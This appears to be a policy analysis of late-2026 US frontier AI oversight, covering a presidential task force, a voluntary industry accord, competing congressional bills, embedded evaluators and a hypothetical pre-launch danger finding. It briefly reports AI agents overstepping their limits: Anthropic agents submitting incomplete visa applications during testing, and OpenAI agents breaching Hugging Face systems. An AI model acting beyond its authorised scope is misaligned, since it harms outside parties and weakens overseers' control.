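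Trump's announcement cites no statute and gives the group no new legal power. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, relaying a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, reports that the group will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". A president can organise his own officials this way without Congress, but the group can't order a company to do anything unless one of its members already has that power. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried or whether it would include reviewing advanced models.

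Clayton describes the job in stronger terms, telling an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. Any official can make such a request, and a company that wants good relations with Washington will probably comply. He is also considering mandatory incident reporting, which would be a real change from relying on requests.

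### The accord and its deadlines

The group's main practical work has been adding dates to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. Each company committed to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

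On 3 December the administration's task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, and agreed the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

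The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish any work. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't specify what they must test.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". But the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that publishing the commitments might let the FTC punish a developer that ignored them. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over disclosure and containment, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the accord.

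That would enforce safety only indirectly. The FTC would have to show, normally after the fact, that a company had misled people. A developer that promised very little and kept its promises might therefore face no enforcement action.

### Whether a release now needs approval

No published federal rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any mandatory licence, and the accord creates no legal duty. The binding rules are narrower and include state reporting laws and any export-control order that Commerce issues.

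In practice, the administration was dictating by July which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a formal licensing bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. That slightly overstates the similarity, because a licence has published conditions and an applicant can appeal against a refusal. A large American developer currently seems to need officials not to object, but there is no public list of what they might object to. The evidence also comes from only a handful of companies, so it doesn't show that a smaller developer would face the same pressure.

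### Three bills, and a fourth

By early December Congress had three serious proposals to replace this arrangement with law. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
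| Regulator | New Commerce regulator; an under secretary for AI security in the July version | CAISI, with blocking power for the commerce secretary | New Commerce regulator |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Can government block a release? | Yes, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Yes, and models must meet federal standards | Yes, because every advanced model needs approval |
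| State law | Keeps stronger laws, overrides weaker ones | Keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws |
| When duties begin | Hashim and colleagues give no date | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Hashim and colleagues give no date |

Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's November revision would keep more protective state laws. Lau and colleagues say the revision would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by early December.

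Under the July version, the under secretary would license the outside assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers that spent more on AI would have heavier duties. The lack of federal safety standards makes the bill easier for industry to accept, but it means assessors would check each company against rules that the company largely wrote.

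In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition instead asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government. They also asked it to require independent audits and allow stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that request. Its sponsors released the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before it went on sale. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, such as those OpenAI's agents took at Hugging Face.

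CAISI could also require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep people meaningfully involved in its AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That is an enormous power for a small testing office, so the bill would need to give CAISI enough staff to use it.

The bill's biggest weakness is its delayed start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, developers could release two or three more generations of models before then.

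The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Licensing would establish most clearly whether a company may release a model, but even harmless releases would have to wait for official approval. The regulator would need enough assessors to avoid a queue.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA the lead role in reviewing AI models before release. He announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. A developer would have to give the NSA a covered model, with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or a substantially modified version. The agency would check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or can help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would generally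 have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

That deadline addresses a weakness of Executive Order 14409, which has no rule for what happens when officials run late. But an understaffed NSA could then let a dangerous model through by default. Another problem is that the bill relies on the NSA for biological expertise that others have, though it requires the agency to coordinate with other departments.

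Congress could also choose the Department of Homeland Security to lead. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown of large systems after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

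### Dario Amodei's proposals, and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to create some of these powers. On 30 November he published five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists:

- Developers would assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
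- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

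Anthropic has begun doing some of this voluntarily. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter wait is a fair compromise for a company whose rivals aren't waiting, but it also shows why he thinks voluntary limits are inadequate.

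David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Established companies might benefit because strict rules burden small rivals more. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute makes a milder argument in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but points out that the leading companies are vulnerable to cheaper models that anyone can download.

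Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

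The November principles are tougher, and some would hurt Anthropic. A 60-to-90-day wait would most hurt the developer with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Amodei notes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the wait could use up much of a lead. Rules on licensed auditors support the capture argument better, because their cost is largely fixed and so is harder for small developers to bear. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by paying for small developers' tests and refusing to let the industry write the standards.

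Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, writing hours after Amodei, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers already have outsiders working inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compares them with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

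In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Using several evaluators gives OpenAI a wider range of skills and limits the influence of any one friendly reviewer. METR's broader access at Anthropic is probably more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement. In both cases the company chooses the evaluators, and redactions can hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous methods. Evaluators should at least be able to send the unredacted report to an official with a security clearance.

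Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change. METR, an independent AI evaluator, can publish a warning, but it can't delay a release, and nobody in government has to respond. The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by putting government evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's October draft would also help, though less, by requiring evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk.

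### A model that crosses the line two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 March. On 1 March its testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, which crosses the government's danger threshold. The developer thinks its safeguards are good enough and wants to keep the launch date. The results below assume that each bill has become law and that its rules are in force, except where noted in the table.

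| Rules | Who could stop the launch | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | Nobody with a clear power; Commerce could try export controls | The model launches |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce, if the model meets the bill's test of danger | The model launches |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | The model launches |
| SAFE AI Act, later | Commerce secretary, who could also enforce federal standards | The developer breaks the law if the model fails those standards |
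| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by refusing approval | The model stays unreleased |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must follow | The developer can launch once the review period ends |

**Under current arrangements**, the developer could call CAISI and ask the NSA whether the model is covered. If it then offered the full 30 days of access, no partner or customer would get the model before 31 March. It could also refuse, in which case Clayton might call the chief executive, and Commerce might send a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, which would raise the same legal doubts. The developer's new auditor and board committee could object, but no agency would have to hear about it.

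**Under the FRONTIER Act**, an outside assessor would probably have examined the company's safety practices. If the revised bill keeps the July wording, the company and officials would then argue about whether the danger was "imminent". The company could say that no attacker had the model yet and nobody had planned an attack. Officials could reply that thousands of people would have it in two weeks.

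**Under the SAFE AI Act**, a government evaluator might see the result the same day. For the first 18 months, the secretary would have to rely on emergency authority, which the sponsors reserve for "a serious and immediate danger" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and that could produce the same argument. Once federal standards applied, officials could point to the standard the model had failed.

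Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval while it investigated the finding. The case would be harder if the regulator had already given approval in February. To cover that case, the law would need to require developers to report new results and allow the regulator to reopen its decision.

**Under the American AI Security Act**, an early start to the review would matter most. If the NSA received the model on 1 March, its review could run until 31 March, or 30 April with an extension. If the developer had handed the model over in early February, the agency would be near the end of its first 30 days by 1 March and could ask for more time.

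Words such as "imminent" and "immediate" suit an explosion better than a dual-use capability, which becomes dangerous as soon as the wrong person can use it. Congress could avoid disputes over whether a danger is imminent by letting a failed test trigger a short, automatic hold. For example, the developer would report the failure within a day and wait up to 14 days to launch. By the end of the hold, the regulator would have to either issue a written order that a court could review quickly or let the launch go ahead. This would delay a harmless model by two weeks at most, and wouldn't require every other model to get a licence.

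### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they will choose which bills get hearings and votes, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies and agencies. They could use that power to get the unpublished review framework, or to ask what the testers found in GPT-6 Astra.

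Democrats can't make law alone with these majorities. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Trump has resisted binding rules, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus in Congress on which ideas should make it into a final bill. Having one Republican sponsor therefore helps the SAFE AI Act, but it would need far more Republican support to become law.

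Bills that haven't passed when the old Congress ends will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors may also have to settle who is in charge of AI within Congress. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel in the House because it would take work away from their own committees.

The quickest route may be for the new majorities to fund CAISI and CISA through spending bills that Trump needs to sign, with reporting requirements attached. The agencies could then hire testers while Congress argued about the rest, though neither would gain the power to stop a model. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations should arrive about a month after the new Congress meets, in time for lawmakers to ask Clayton which ones need a statute.
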